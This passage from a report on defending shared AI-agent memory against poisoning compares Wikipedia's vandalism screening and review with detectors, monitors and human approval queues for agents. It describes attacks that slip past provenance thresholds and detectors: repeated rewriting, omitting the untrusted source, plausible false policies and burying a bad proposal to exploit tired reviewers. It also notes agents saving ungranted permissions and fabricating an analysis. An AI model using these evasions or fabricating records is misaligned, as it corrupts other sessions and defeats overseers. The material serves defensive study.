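Models also attribute statements to people who never made them. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites work in which agents saved permissions that nobody had granted, even when no attacker was involved. Recording the user as the source of such an entry would make the error more harmful, because the system would give the invented permission a high trust label.

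MemLineage has to decide which earlier entries influenced a new one, and each method has a drawback. It can count everything in the agent's context, which misses little but makes labels sink quickly. Or it can have a second model score each earlier entry's influence from 0 to 1 and ignore those at or below a threshold $\tau$. With higher labels for more trusted material, the rule is

$$L(\text{new}) = \min_{p \,:\, w(p) > \tau} L(p)$$

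where $w(p)$ is the influence of an earlier entry $p$. The threshold stops labels from sinking because of entries that hardly mattered, but it also gives an attacker something to exploit. With $\tau = 0.3$, an attack succeeded when the untrusted source had a score of 0.2. Repeated rewriting has a similar effect. If the score starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 30% at each step, the fifth step has a score of

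$$0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$$

which is below the threshold, so the entry loses its untrusted label.

An attack also succeeded when the agent left the untrusted source out of the record, because MemLineage treats an entry with no known sources as trusted by default. A stricter setting blocked this attack by refusing sensitive actions based on such entries. The stricter setting also blocked one of four harmless tasks, the one in which a user had saved a direct reminder to send an email.

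Telling agents to check the origin of memories does not replace enforcement by the surrounding program. In the experiments with the fake compliance memo, Leong gave nine open models a system prompt with four security rules. One rule required them to verify the origin of recalled facts, and another required them to refuse if a recalled fact contained an instruction to send data outside. The attack still succeeded in 77.8% of runs.

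### Spotting attacks from the record

A record can also cover what a session does after reading an entry, so a monitor could look for suspicious sequences. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) tested one such sequence, in which an agent reads its memory and then sends data out. When the agent could get the attacker's address only by calling a memory tool, the log showed that call before the data left in all 289 successful attacks examined.

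If the surrounding program adds the entry to the context, as with a start-up file, the agent makes no tool call, so the tool-call log doesn't record the read. Developers can record these reads by also logging the program's own retrievals.

False alarms are harder to fix. An agent that looks up a customer's address and then emails the customer produces the same sequence of actions as an attack. Across 13 models and 4,160 runs, the monitor's false-alarm rate was between 24.7% and 57.6%. If one session in a hundred were an attack, at most 3.85% of alarms would be correct, or one real attack for every 25 false alarms. A check for unfamiliar recipients flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to people outside the company. Combining this check with the monitor still flagged 45% of them.

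Records of origin are less useful for detecting bad entries than for deciding what an entry may justify and tracing the damage after someone finds a bad one.

### What page protection costs on Wikipedia

Wikipedia lets anyone edit most articles but restricts editing on some pages, usually because of vandalism or repeated disputes. On the English edition, semi-protection blocks edits by people without an account and by accounts that are less than four days old or have fewer than ten edits. A stronger level requires an account at least 30 days old with at least 500 edits, and full protection allows only administrators to edit.

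Such limits can also discourage good contributors. *Peer Produced Friction* (Ajmani, Vincent and Chancellor, 2023) compared protected articles about internet culture with similar unprotected ones. The two groups showed different trends in editors' engagement and in how evenly editors shared the work. The comparison can't completely separate the effects of protection from the effects of the trouble that led to it.

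In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (2021), Hill and Shaw tested a related restriction more cleanly by studying 136 wikis that suddenly began to require an account for editing. The change kept out much low-quality work, but most of the contributions it deterred were higher quality. Even people who already had accounts contributed less.

Part of this problem doesn't apply to agents. A volunteer who can't fix a mistake may never come back, whereas an agent that can't save an entry today will try again in its next session. The store still loses what the agent learned, and the next agent has to work it out again. A candidate store reduces that loss by keeping the proposal until someone can endorse it. Like Wikipedia's volunteers, the developers who use the agents may also give up, and stop correcting an agent if their corrections never reach anyone else.

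Wikipedia's edit-count thresholds would be a poor model for agents. An agent that saves 40 entries a day reaches 500 in under two weeks, and a long record is little assurance that a session is safe when it has just read a malicious page. Wikipedia's practice of protecting a few pages and leaving the rest open suits agents better, since a team can lock the start-up files that every session loads and still let agents write to the searchable store.

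## Automatic screening of proposed entries

Besides page protection, which depends on who is editing, Wikipedia uses programs that examine the edits themselves. These programs score each edit by how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold, the program reverts the edit, blocks it or flags it for a person to review. A lower threshold catches more harmful edits but also more good ones. No threshold separates the two perfectly, because some good edits score higher than some harmful ones.

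### How ClueBot NG sets its threshold

ClueBot NG, a program run by volunteers, reverts vandalism on English Wikipedia, usually within seconds. According to its Wikipedia page, *User:ClueBot NG*, earlier bots looked for blacklisted words and other fixed signs. They caught only 5% to 10% of vandalism and reverted quite a few good edits, because many of those signs also appear in legitimate writing.

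ClueBot NG learns from edits that people have already labelled as vandalism or constructive. It handles a new edit in three steps:

1. For each added word and two-word phrase, it compares how often vandals and constructive editors have added it before. Words that are rare in vandalism count in the edit's favour.
2. A neural network combines the results with other statistics about the edit to produce a score between 0 and 1.
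3. If the score is above the threshold, the bot reverts the edit, with a few exceptions. For example, it leaves users on a whitelist alone, and it usually reverts the same user on the same page only once a day.

ClueBot NG's operators set a cap on the share of constructive edits the bot may wrongly revert, and a program finds the threshold that catches the most vandalism within that cap. The program uses a separate set of human-reviewed edits, because testing the bot on its own training data would make it look too accurate. With a cap of 0.25%, the bot caught about 55% of vandalism. The operators later lowered the cap to 0.1%, which reduced the share caught to about 40%.

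Suppose people make 100,000 constructive edits and 5,000 acts of vandalism. Under the stricter cap, the bot wrongly reverts 100 constructive edits instead of 250, but it misses 750 more acts of vandalism. That may be a good tradeoff on Wikipedia, where volunteers can catch what the bot misses. A team whose agents share a memory store could reasonably accept more false alarms, because agents don't quit when their entries are wrongly rejected, as volunteers might, and a harmful entry may affect another session within minutes.

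### How flags change what reviewers do

ORES, a scoring service for Wikipedia, estimated the probability that an edit was damaging, and people decided how to handle it. A tool called RCFilters used the estimate to put coloured flags beside edits in the list of recent changes, marking them as "maybe damaging", "likely damaging" or "very likely damaging".

TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, measured what the flags did on 23 language editions. They compared edits scoring just above a threshold with edits scoring just below it. The two groups are nearly equal in quality, so the flag probably caused any sudden jump in reverts at the threshold.

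On English Wikipedia, moderators reverted about 6% of edits just below the "maybe damaging" threshold and 17% just above it. The share rose from 25% to 47% at the "likely damaging" threshold and from 73% to 80% at the "very likely damaging" threshold. The table shows the percentage of edits reverted for editors with and without an account.

| Threshold | No account: unflagged | No account: flagged | Account: unflagged | Account: flagged |
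|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 13.5 | 19.2 | 4.6 | 14.3 |
| Likely damaging | 33.5 | 50.2 | 15.5 | 44.5 |

Moderators reverted unflagged edits by people without accounts two to three times as often as unflagged edits with similar scores by account holders. Flags narrowed this gap, mainly because moderators reverted more edits by account holders. But a "maybe damaging" flag widened the gap between account holders with a profile page and those without one, which is a common sign of a newcomer. The flag raised the revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1% for those without a page, and from 4.0% to 7.4% for those with one.

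The extra reverts don't seem to have been mostly mistakes. For editors without an account, a third person undid only about 3% of the reverts near the two higher thresholds, and flags slightly lowered that share. This measure misses wrong reverts that nobody noticed. A follow-up by Leijie Wang and Haiyi Zhu replicated much of the study and found that the effect may differ between Wikipedia communities.

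If reviewers focus on agents' entries that score above a threshold, an entry just below it will get much less scrutiny than an almost identical one just above it. An attacker then only has to lower an entry's score a little to avoid most of that scrutiny.

### Why a threshold has to fit its store

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has moved its scoring models from ORES to a newer service called Lift Wing. Lift Wing offers "Revert Risk" models in place of the old "damaging" and "good faith" ones, according to *Help migrate WikiLoop*, a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. A tool called Automoderator uses the new scores to revert edits automatically. Administrators can set its threshold from 0.85 to 1. The advice in one Phabricator message is to start at a high value, such as 0.99, and lower it while checking for false positives.

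A threshold that works on one wiki may fail on another. Wikimedia staff had estimated from Indonesian Wikipedia that a threshold of 0.87 would give Automoderator an error rate of about 1%. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* describes a trial of this threshold on a week of edits to Simple English Wikipedia in January 2026. Automoderator would have reverted more than 500 of the 4,508 edits, about as many as the 509 that people and bots actually reverted. A program is unlikely to catch nearly every bad edit without also reverting good ones, so the staff concluded that the threshold was probably wrong for that wiki.

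Software changes can also cause screening errors. Around the time of the move to Lift Wing, Finnish Wikipedia's recent changes list began labeling nearly all edits "very likely bad faith", according to a bug report on Wikimedia Phabricator.

Wikipedia records which edits people later revert, so staff can use that record to recalibrate a model that screens edits. An analysis of about 3.4 million German Wikipedia edits, posted on Wikimedia Phabricator, found that a score threshold of 0.56 would flag 15% of the edits that nobody had reverted. A team could calibrate a screen for its agents' memory in the same way, but only if it records which entries turn out to be bad.

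### Detectors tested on memory poisoning

Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors on MPBench as released, then retrained or adapted three of them to detect memory poisoning and tested those again. Strong-signal attacks contain a command or conspicuous repetition, and weak-signal attacks look like ordinary content. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | All attacks caught | Strong-signal caught | Weak-signal caught | Harmless text flagged |
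|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33 | 51.67 | 18.34 | 0.33 |
| DataFilter | 23.00 | 28.86 | 10.74 | 53.33 |
| CommandSans | 52.33 | 68.33 | 28.34 | 45.00 |
| PromptArmor | 67.67 | 84.44 | 42.50 | 1.00 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67 | 48.33 | 46.66 | 5.33 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00 | 72.78 | 43.33 | 8.67 |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60 | 74.45 | 42.34 | 2.67 |

PromptArmor, which prompts a 70-billion-parameter language model to look for injections, did best. DataFilter was counterproductive here because it flagged harmless text more than twice as often as it flagged attacks.

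Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining brought no meaningful improvement. This slightly understates the gains for CommandSans, whose false alarms fell from 45% to 9%, and PIGuard, which caught far more weak-signal attacks than before. But PIGuard's false alarms rose sixteenfold, adapting PromptArmor made it slightly worse, and every detector missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks.

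A plausible false policy is hard to detect because it looks like a true one. In one MPBench case, a network guide states that re-entering your password at a certain helpdesk address is standard procedure for staying on the Wi-Fi. Many companies have a rule like this. Whether the entry is harmful depends on who owns the address, which a detector can't determine from the wording. An instruction to "remember for future sessions" that the user wants to skip security checks is much easier to spot.

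Torres and colleagues found an even wider gap with their malicious emails. PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85% of the emails that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. DataFilter caught none of either kind.

The overall detection rate therefore depends on the mix of attacks in the test. PromptArmor's 67.67% is for a mix in which 60% of attacks have a strong signal, but a real attacker could use only attacks without one.

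### When most alarms are false

When attacks are rare, most of the entries a detector flags can be harmless, even if it flags only a small share of all harmless entries. Suppose agents propose 10,000 entries, of which 100 are poisoned, and PromptArmor performs as it did on MPBench.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 poisoned entries | 68 | 32 |
| 9,900 good entries | 99 | 9,801 |

The share of alarms that are right is

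$$\frac{68}{68 + 99} \approx 41\%$$

If only 10 of the 10,000 entries were poisoned, the detector would flag about 7 of them along with 100 good ones, so about 6% of the flagged entries would be poisoned. If 100 entries were poisoned and all of them were weak-signal attacks, the detector would miss 57 or 58 of them, and 30% of the flagged entries would be poisoned.

*ConsistencyGate* (2026) measures a screen by the share of stored entries that are false and the share of correct proposals that the screen admits. PromptArmor does quite well in the example, cutting the poisoned share of the store from 1% to 0.33% while admitting 99% of correct proposals.

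The false alarms matter less if the program sends flagged entries to a person instead of deleting them. Fifty agents that together propose 2,000 entries a day would take five days to reach 10,000, and the detector would flag about 33 a day. One person could read those in about half an hour, compared with 33 hours for all 2,000. The 32 poisoned entries the detector missed would still be in the store.

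### Screening at the moment of writing

The four detectors look for malicious text as it arrives. Dash and colleagues argue that a defence should instead examine what the agent is about to store and check whether the agent is permitted to keep it and act on it.

Gao and colleagues compared several checks of this kind on their MemPoison benchmark. The table gives the percentage of attacks that achieved the attacker's goal, averaged over ten models. Some attacks used a single harmful entry, some split the harm across several entries, and some planted an entry that takes effect only in a certain situation, such as when the agent prepares a monthly report. The last column gives accuracy on the same tasks without an attack.

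| Defence | Single entry | Split | Dormant | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 52 | 77 | 94.4 |
| PromptGuard (injection detector) | 13 | 30 | 35 | 93.3 |
| Consistency check | 5 | 23 | 28 | 93.7 |
| Language model as judge | 12 | 22 | 19 | 93.8 |
| Standard perplexity filter | 50 | 45 | 69 | 61.3 |
| Combined defence | 4 | 12 | 14 | 93.8 |

The consistency check nearly eliminated attacks that used a single entry, such as a claim that the company's server has moved to the attacker's address. Attacks split across several entries are harder to stop because each entry is plausible by itself. The combined defence did best, but it also changes how the agent retrieves entries, so its results aren't due to screening alone. The perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds improbable, did a lot of damage and stopped few attacks, although a customised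 version worked much better.

The defences other than that filter lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less. The true loss is probably larger, because the runs without an attack don't test whether a check would also reject a true announcement that the server has moved. In those runs, the agent answered the later question without first receiving the planted message.

A consistency check can miss almost all sourced false entries. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested the check used by A-MemGuard, a defence, on four model families. The check rejected 18% of false entries with one family, 1% with another and none with the other two. With one of those two, it also withheld a third of the true entries. The false entries came with source text that supported them, so the check had no grounds for rejecting them. Circular citations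 got false claims past Wikipedia's editors in the same way.

The questions that a judge has to answer also matter. Torres and colleagues built a defence called AM-Sentry in several versions. The loosest asks a model only whether an entry would be useful, and with three of the four models tested it let through about 80% of attacks or more. The strictest has a model score the entry from 0 to 1 on seven points, with higher scores for safer or better-supported entries. The program rejects the entry if it scores below 0.6 on vulnerability, which measures whether the entry could change the agent's behaviour. Otherwise it averages the scores for sensitivity and source into $C$, averages the other four into $N$, and rejects the entry if

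$$0.6\,C + 0.4\,N < 0.4$$

A second model then looks for signs that the entry has manipulated the first.

An entry from an unknown outsider scores 0 for its source. With full marks on everything else, it still gets $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.7$ and passes. A bad source alone therefore doesn't get an entry rejected, and the defence relies heavily on the vulnerability score.

The strictest version reduced the share of attacks that reached the store from about 98% to 15%, averaged over GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small and older model, 77% still got through. Usefulness fell only slightly. In the agent that Torres and colleagues describe in most detail, answers were scored from 0 to 1 on how closely they matched the correct ones, and the score typically fell by no more than 0.04.

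### What screening costs when nobody is attacking

In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the side effects of screening, using only harmless conversations. A language model examined each message before the memory system extracted anything from it. The model blocked 9 of 2,250 messages (0.4%), and screening increased token use by 1.5%. Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy, but the study could have missed a loss of a few percentage points.

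Those conversations were everyday chat. A company's working notes contain more instructions, addresses and policies, so they are more likely to resemble an attack. Bhowmik also cites a test of tool-using agents in which a prompt-injection detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

Screening for mistakes can have far greater drawbacks than screening for attacks. In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi (2026) tested GovMem, a system that decides which lessons from agents' work records should become reusable memories, taking into account whether the records behind a lesson depend on one another. On 120 real candidates labelled by people, GovMem reduced the rate of false promotion (storing lessons that should not be stored) to 3.2%, from 37.1% under a simpler check. On the candidates held back for a final test, the rate was 11.1%. But GovMem sent 69% of candidates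 to a person for review and directly stored only 45% of the lessons worth keeping. Qi presents it as a tool for diagnosis, not as an efficient automatic writer.

One way to reduce the burden of screening is to be strict only where errors are common. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026) examined 4,715 statements that a memory system had extracted from material about 100 fictional people. Some categories of statement were less faithful to their sources than others, and a screen that accounted for category made the stored statements more accurate.

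### Attackers who adapt

Torres and colleagues tested AM-Sentry only against attackers who didn't know about it, so its 15% figure may be too optimistic. *Hidden in Memory* reports that some defences made assistants less likely to store planted memories, but that the protection varied between models and was brittle against attackers who adapted.

An attacker can also simply try again. PromptArmor missed 57.5% of weak-signal attacks on MPBench. If the results of separate attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of three would pass is

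$$1 - 0.425^3 \approx 92\%$$

An attacker who can run the same detector can keep revising a draft until it passes, then send it. Repeated attempts against the store itself are easier to notice if the screen records the source of every entry it rejects. Three rejected entries from one website are a good reason to re-examine that site's accepted entries.

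## Review before an entry takes effect

Screening lets most entries into the store immediately. With prepublication review, a proposed entry waits in a queue, and sessions keep reading the old version of the store until someone approves the change. Some editions of Wikipedia have worked this way since 2008, so there is good evidence of what review keeps out and how much work it takes.

### How Flagged Revisions works

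Flagged Revisions is an optional part of the software that runs Wikipedia. German Wikipedia adopted it first, and about two dozen other language editions followed. Edits by trusted editors appear immediately. Edits by anyone else wait in a queue, and readers continue to see the last approved version. A volunteer with reviewing rights can approve the edit, undo it, or improve it and publish the result.

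People without an account remain untrusted no matter how much they edit. Account holders become trusted automatically when they pass thresholds that each edition sets. German Wikipedia requires 300 edits and 30 edit comments.

If someone builds on an edit that is still awaiting review, the newer edit stays hidden too. The article then has two versions, the one readers see and a newer, hidden one.

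### What changed on 17 Wikipedias

Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 language editions for 12 months before and 12 months after each adopted the system. They used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the months before a change and another to the months after it:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_w t + \beta_1\,\text{on} + \beta_2\,(\text{on} \times t) + \varepsilon$$

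Here $t$ is the month, $\beta_w$ is each wiki's trend, and "on" is 1 once the system is running and 0 before. $\beta_1$ is the immediate jump at adoption, and $\beta_2$ is the change in the trend. Because the wikis differ greatly in size, the researchers measured each wiki's outcomes in standard deviations of its own monthly figures. The table shows $\beta_1$.

| Outcome | No account | First edit with an account | Returning account holders | Everyone |
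|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected edits that readers could see | −1.78 | −1.76 | −0.35 | −1.27 |
| All rejected edits | −0.54 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Share of edits rejected | −0.08 | 0.10 | −0.22 | −0.33 |
| Number of edits | −0.63 | 0.00 | −0.29 | −0.32 |

As its designers intended, the system let far fewer bad edits reach readers, and the drop was largest for people whose edits had to wait for review. The researchers counted an edit as rejected if someone reverted it, and as visible only if it was published before the revert. The result therefore shows that reviewers rarely approved an edit that someone later reverted. It does not measure mistakes that reviewers approved and nobody noticed.

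Review did not clearly lead people to make better edits, since the share of edits rejected hardly changed among those it affected. But the study could reliably detect only improvements of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a smaller one.

The best evidence of a downside is that people without an account edited less, though the paper is inconsistent about how strong this evidence is. The estimate is −0.626 with a p-value of 0.003. Because Tran and colleagues ran several tests, they set a stricter threshold of 0.05/8 = 0.00625. The result meets that threshold, but they write that it does not survive the correction, and their table doesn't mark it as surviving. The total number of edits did not clearly fall.

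The effect on newcomers was very small. Before adoption, about 67% of new account holders whose first edit never appeared edited again within 60 days. Adoption lowered that figure by one or two percentage points.

### Why some communities scaled it back

Most editions of Wikipedia don't review edits before they take effect, which is odd if review keeps out bad edits with so few drawbacks. Tran, Take and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation*, looked for the reasons in 67 documents, mostly discussions among editors, and in seven interviews. German Wikipedians had voted 905 to 362 to keep Flagged Revisions after a trial year. English Wikipedians concluded that they couldn't review edits to hundreds of thousands of articles. After years of trials, they kept a much narrower version called Pending Changes, mainly for articles that attract a lot of vandalism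 but few edits. In 2017, the Wikimedia Foundation stopped installing Flagged Revisions on new wikis.

Some editors objected to the division between reviewers and everyone else, and others feared that newcomers would leave if their edits didn't appear at once. Hungarian administrators tested the second concern by switching the system off for a time in 2017. They didn't see noticeably more newcomers stay.

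The workload problem is easier to document. The table shows how long pages with pending edits had been waiting on six editions, in hours.

| Edition | Median | Longest 5% waited at least |
|---|---|---|
| German | 2 | 24 |
| Polish | 2 | 43 |
| Hungarian | 4 | 127 |
| Albanian | 48 | 4,159 |
| Russian | 326 | 732 |
| Ukrainian | 648 | 4,073 |

The typical wait for review was two hours on German Wikipedia and 27 days on Ukrainian Wikipedia, where some pages had waited more than five months. The number of reviewers explains part of the difference. At the time of the 2022 study, German Wikipedia had almost 20,000 reviewers and Russian Wikipedia had about 2,400. Some smaller communities stopped holding back unreviewed edits and showed readers the newest version, which removed most of the protection.

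Narrowing the scope of review shortens the wait. According to Wikipedia's help page on pending changes, edits under the English system rarely waited more than a day or two for review as of February 2025, and the queue was often empty.

Reviewers also disagreed about what they were approving. A moderator on Polish Wikipedia said that the software has reviewers check only for obvious vandalism, but that some demand much more. An English editor pointed out that any reader can spot obvious vandalism, but most reviewers lack the knowledge to catch subtle errors. English Wikipedia's pending changes page defines review as a quick check for clearly inappropriate content, such as vandalism and copyright violations, so approval there doesn't mean that a statement is true. A team that reviews agents' entries needs an equally clear rule, because agents may treat an approved entry as a verified one.

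### The same queue with agents

Unlike volunteers, agents don't give up when they have to wait, so the main drawbacks of review are the work it creates for reviewers and the delay in updating the shared memory.

Suppose that agents propose 500 entries a day and that a reviewer needs two minutes to read each one and glance at its source:

$$500 \times 2 \text{ minutes} = 1{,}000 \text{ minutes} \approx 17 \text{ hours}$$

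If agents propose 500 entries a day and each takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all is full-time work for more than two people. If the team can spare one person for only two hours a day, that person reviews 60 proposals and leaves 440. After ten working days, the backlog is 4,400 proposals, and a new proposal will wait about 73 working days for review.

Delay does the most harm when the proposal is a correction. If the online shop moves its staging database, its agents keep reading the old address until someone approves the new one. Sessions that can't see the queue may also rediscover the same fact and propose it again, which adds to the backlog. A team could let agents mark an approved entry as possibly out of date while the new text waits for review. An attacker could use these marks to cast doubt on true entries, but not to replace them.

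Introducing review also creates an initial backlog. When wikis switched on Flagged Revisions, the software also sent reviewers earlier edits by untrusted users, and the number of reverts jumped that month. A team that adds review to an existing store faces a similar backlog, because nobody has checked the old entries and they are already influencing sessions.

### Approval queues in current products

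Several products now hold agents' entries until a person approves them. The software company Sema4.ai describes one approval queue in *Author shared memories*. An agent can propose a memory during a conversation, often after a user corrects it, and the proposal joins a list headed "Waiting for review". Only administrators and users with a "builder" role can approve it. An approved memory is labeled "Learned" if an agent proposed it and "Manual" if a person wrote it, and it can have an expiry date. A log records every approval, edit and deletion.

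The reviewer sees the proposed text, its tags, its scope and when it was proposed. That may be enough for someone who already knows the subject, but anyone else would also need the source. Builders can publish their own memories without review, much as trusted editors can on German Wikipedia.

Google's *Auto Memory*, a feature of the coding agent Gemini CLI, searches past sessions for lessons worth keeping and puts its drafts in an inbox for review. It can't edit the active memory files. By default it drafts nothing unless the evidence is strong, so many runs produce nothing to review. Augment Code's *How we built Memory Review* (2025) says the company added a review step to its coding agent because low-quality entries had piled up and users could check what the agent saved only by opening the raw memory file.

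If the store is kept in text files under version control, a team can use the review process it already has for code. An agent opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can inspect and comment on before someone accepts it. The reviewer sees which words the agent added or removed. For example, if an agent shortens the shop's testing instructions and drops the exception for refund tests, the reviewer can see the deletion.

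Google's *Memory & State Management* describes a bot that keeps its lessons in a file in the Gemini CLI repository. Worker agents may only suggest changes to that file, and one coordinating agent decides what to write. This rule is part of the bot's written instructions, so a worker could break it unless the surrounding software also blocks workers from writing to the file.

Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a way to review a whole store at once. A model reads the store and up to 100 past sessions, then builds a reorganised copy with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. The original stays unchanged, so a person can inspect the copy before adopting or deleting it. Reviewing the whole copy interrupts people less often than reviewing each change separately, but it is harder, because the model may have dropped an exception anywhere in the store.

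### People who approve by habit

The closest evidence on how carefully people review agents' proposals comes from reviews of commands and code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users review them carelessly.

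An experiment gives stronger evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code, and once in each session it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its own product.

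Users behave differently when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, and reject 39% of plans. They probably reject some because they want a different approach, not because they see danger. Still, people seem to engage more with occasional substantial proposals than with constant small ones, so they may review a daily list of related changes better than 60 separate prompts.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub between January and July 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. They also made 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Meanwhile, approval of people's pull requests in the same repositories fell, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient with everyone.

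The agents may have improved during those months, which would have made it reasonable to approve more of their work. The researchers had no measure of code quality to rule this out. The median time before a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because queues were longer. Reviewers were writing fewer comments, but *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, found that the comments had not become vaguer or more repetitive.

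*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said that when they remained unsure about a pull request, they were more likely to withhold approval if it came from an agent than if it came from a person. Their actual behavior may differ when many pull requests are waiting for review.

Often nobody reviews agents' work. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found that 61% received no review. Other AI tools were the only reviewers for 59% of the rest. People took part in reviewing 16% of all the pull requests.

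A fairer comparison suggests that those figures don't reflect neglect of agents' work in particular. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. But people reviewed only 6% of the agents' pull requests without any AI tool, compared with 17% of the people's.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents produce more than people can properly check, and warns that this can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails. A team can test its review queue, as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a harmless fake proposal that a careful reviewer should reject.

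*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists several other measures, including rotating reviewers between tasks, auditing past decisions, and keeping people from approving work that benefits them. At the shop, a developer who is waiting for an agent to finish shouldn't approve its entries. Yu and colleagues also suggest a second look at long runs of approvals by one person, but they didn't test whether this helps.

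### Models as reviewers

In Anthropic's experiment, a model did much better than the testers. It blocked 89.0% of the same dangerous commands, and its success rate did not fall in longer sessions. The testers caught only six commands that the model missed, so combining the two would have raised the total to 89.6%. The comparison doesn't include how many harmless commands the model would have blocked.

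This result may not apply to memory entries. The commands were clearly dangerous from their text alone, but a false server address looks just like a true one. A model reviewer may also miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the entry, as GPT-5.4 did when it regraded Claude Haiku's answers.

Giving a reviewer more information can help more than adding a second reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's model reviewer with synthetic examples and reported which ones got through. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, and much of the improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. A system that reviews memory entries could similarly give the reviewer the original source and let it run a test.

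OpenClaw's *Collection review* documentation describes an automatic mode in which an agent reviews its stored procedures every week. The agent simplifies them, merges those that overlap and deletes obsolete ones, treating their contents as material to review rather than instructions to follow. This can reduce clutter, but an agent that accepted a harmful step when it wrote a procedure may well accept it again.

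### Deciding which entries a person sees

If people can check only a fraction of the proposals, the team has to choose that fraction well. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who decides whether an agent may carry out risky actions and who gets tired. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on $\ell$, the number of items reviewed so far:

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0,\, \ell - C)\big)$$

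The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of $C$ items. Beyond that, the chance of catching a dangerous action drops by two percentage points with each additional item until it reaches 20%. With $C = 25$, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy sent 64% of all actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

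Sending reviewers fewer items helps in Turan's simulation because Turan assumed that reviewers tire, so the result isn't evidence that real reviewers do. Anthropic's testers did get worse as sessions went on, but they were already far from perfect at the start.

The same formula shows what good selection could be worth to the shop. If one person rushed through all 500 proposals in a day, they would catch about 27% of the bad ones. If the team instead chose the 60 riskiest proposals and these included 80% of the bad ones, the reviewer would catch

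$$0.80 \times 0.79 \approx 63\%$$

A reviewer who reads 60 proposals has, on average, a 0.79 chance of catching a bad entry among them. Reviewing only a selected 60 catches more bad entries than reviewing every proposal, as long as those 60 include more than about a third of the bad ones.

An attacker can exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one harmful proposal among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when a policy sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions, while a policy that sent 26% stopped the attack until there were about 100 harmless actions. With enough harmless actions, both policies failed equally often.

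Some Wikipedias already review easy cases automatically. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Outreachy 31* describes a bot that does this for edits on Finnish Wikipedia. For agents, a screening score can help choose which entries a person should review, but the choice should also depend on how much damage a bad entry could do. The shop could require a person's approval for start-up files, procedures, server addresses and any change to an approved entry. A program could approve a build command after running it successfully in an isolated environment, and an agent's private notes could skip review.

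*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* calls the method that decides which entries last a "selection regime". It describes four.

| Regime | What decides | What it handles well | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned | Nothing, so every candidate stays | Quick, effortless saving | False entries persist |
| Automatic | Tests or performance scores | Qualities that a program can measure | Entries that score well without being good |
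| Constitutional or hybrid | Principles that people write and a program applies | Large numbers of similar decisions | Cases the principles don't cover |
| Human-ratified | A person or a committee | Judgement and consistency | Bottlenecks and the reviewer's own bias |

The paper treats these as options for different kinds of entry, not as a ranking. It reserves the strictest review for lessons that every agent will share, and applies lighter rules to private notes, archives and the status of current projects. It also recommends keeping rejected proposals on record, which would let a reviewer quickly dismiss a proposal the team had already considered.

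The paper's evidence comes from one working system with human approval. Before its operator introduced review, three plausible but false entries had stayed in a memory file until an audit found them. Under the new rules, a reviewer rejected a faulty version of the system's records and later accepted a corrected one. Even with review, an agent made up an analysis of a source it had not read. The operator recorded the failure and approved a new rule that agents must abstain in such cases. The paper does not compare the system with another regime. The system held only 12 records of events and eight principles, so its operator never had to deal with hundreds of proposals a day.

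## Checking an entry when it is read

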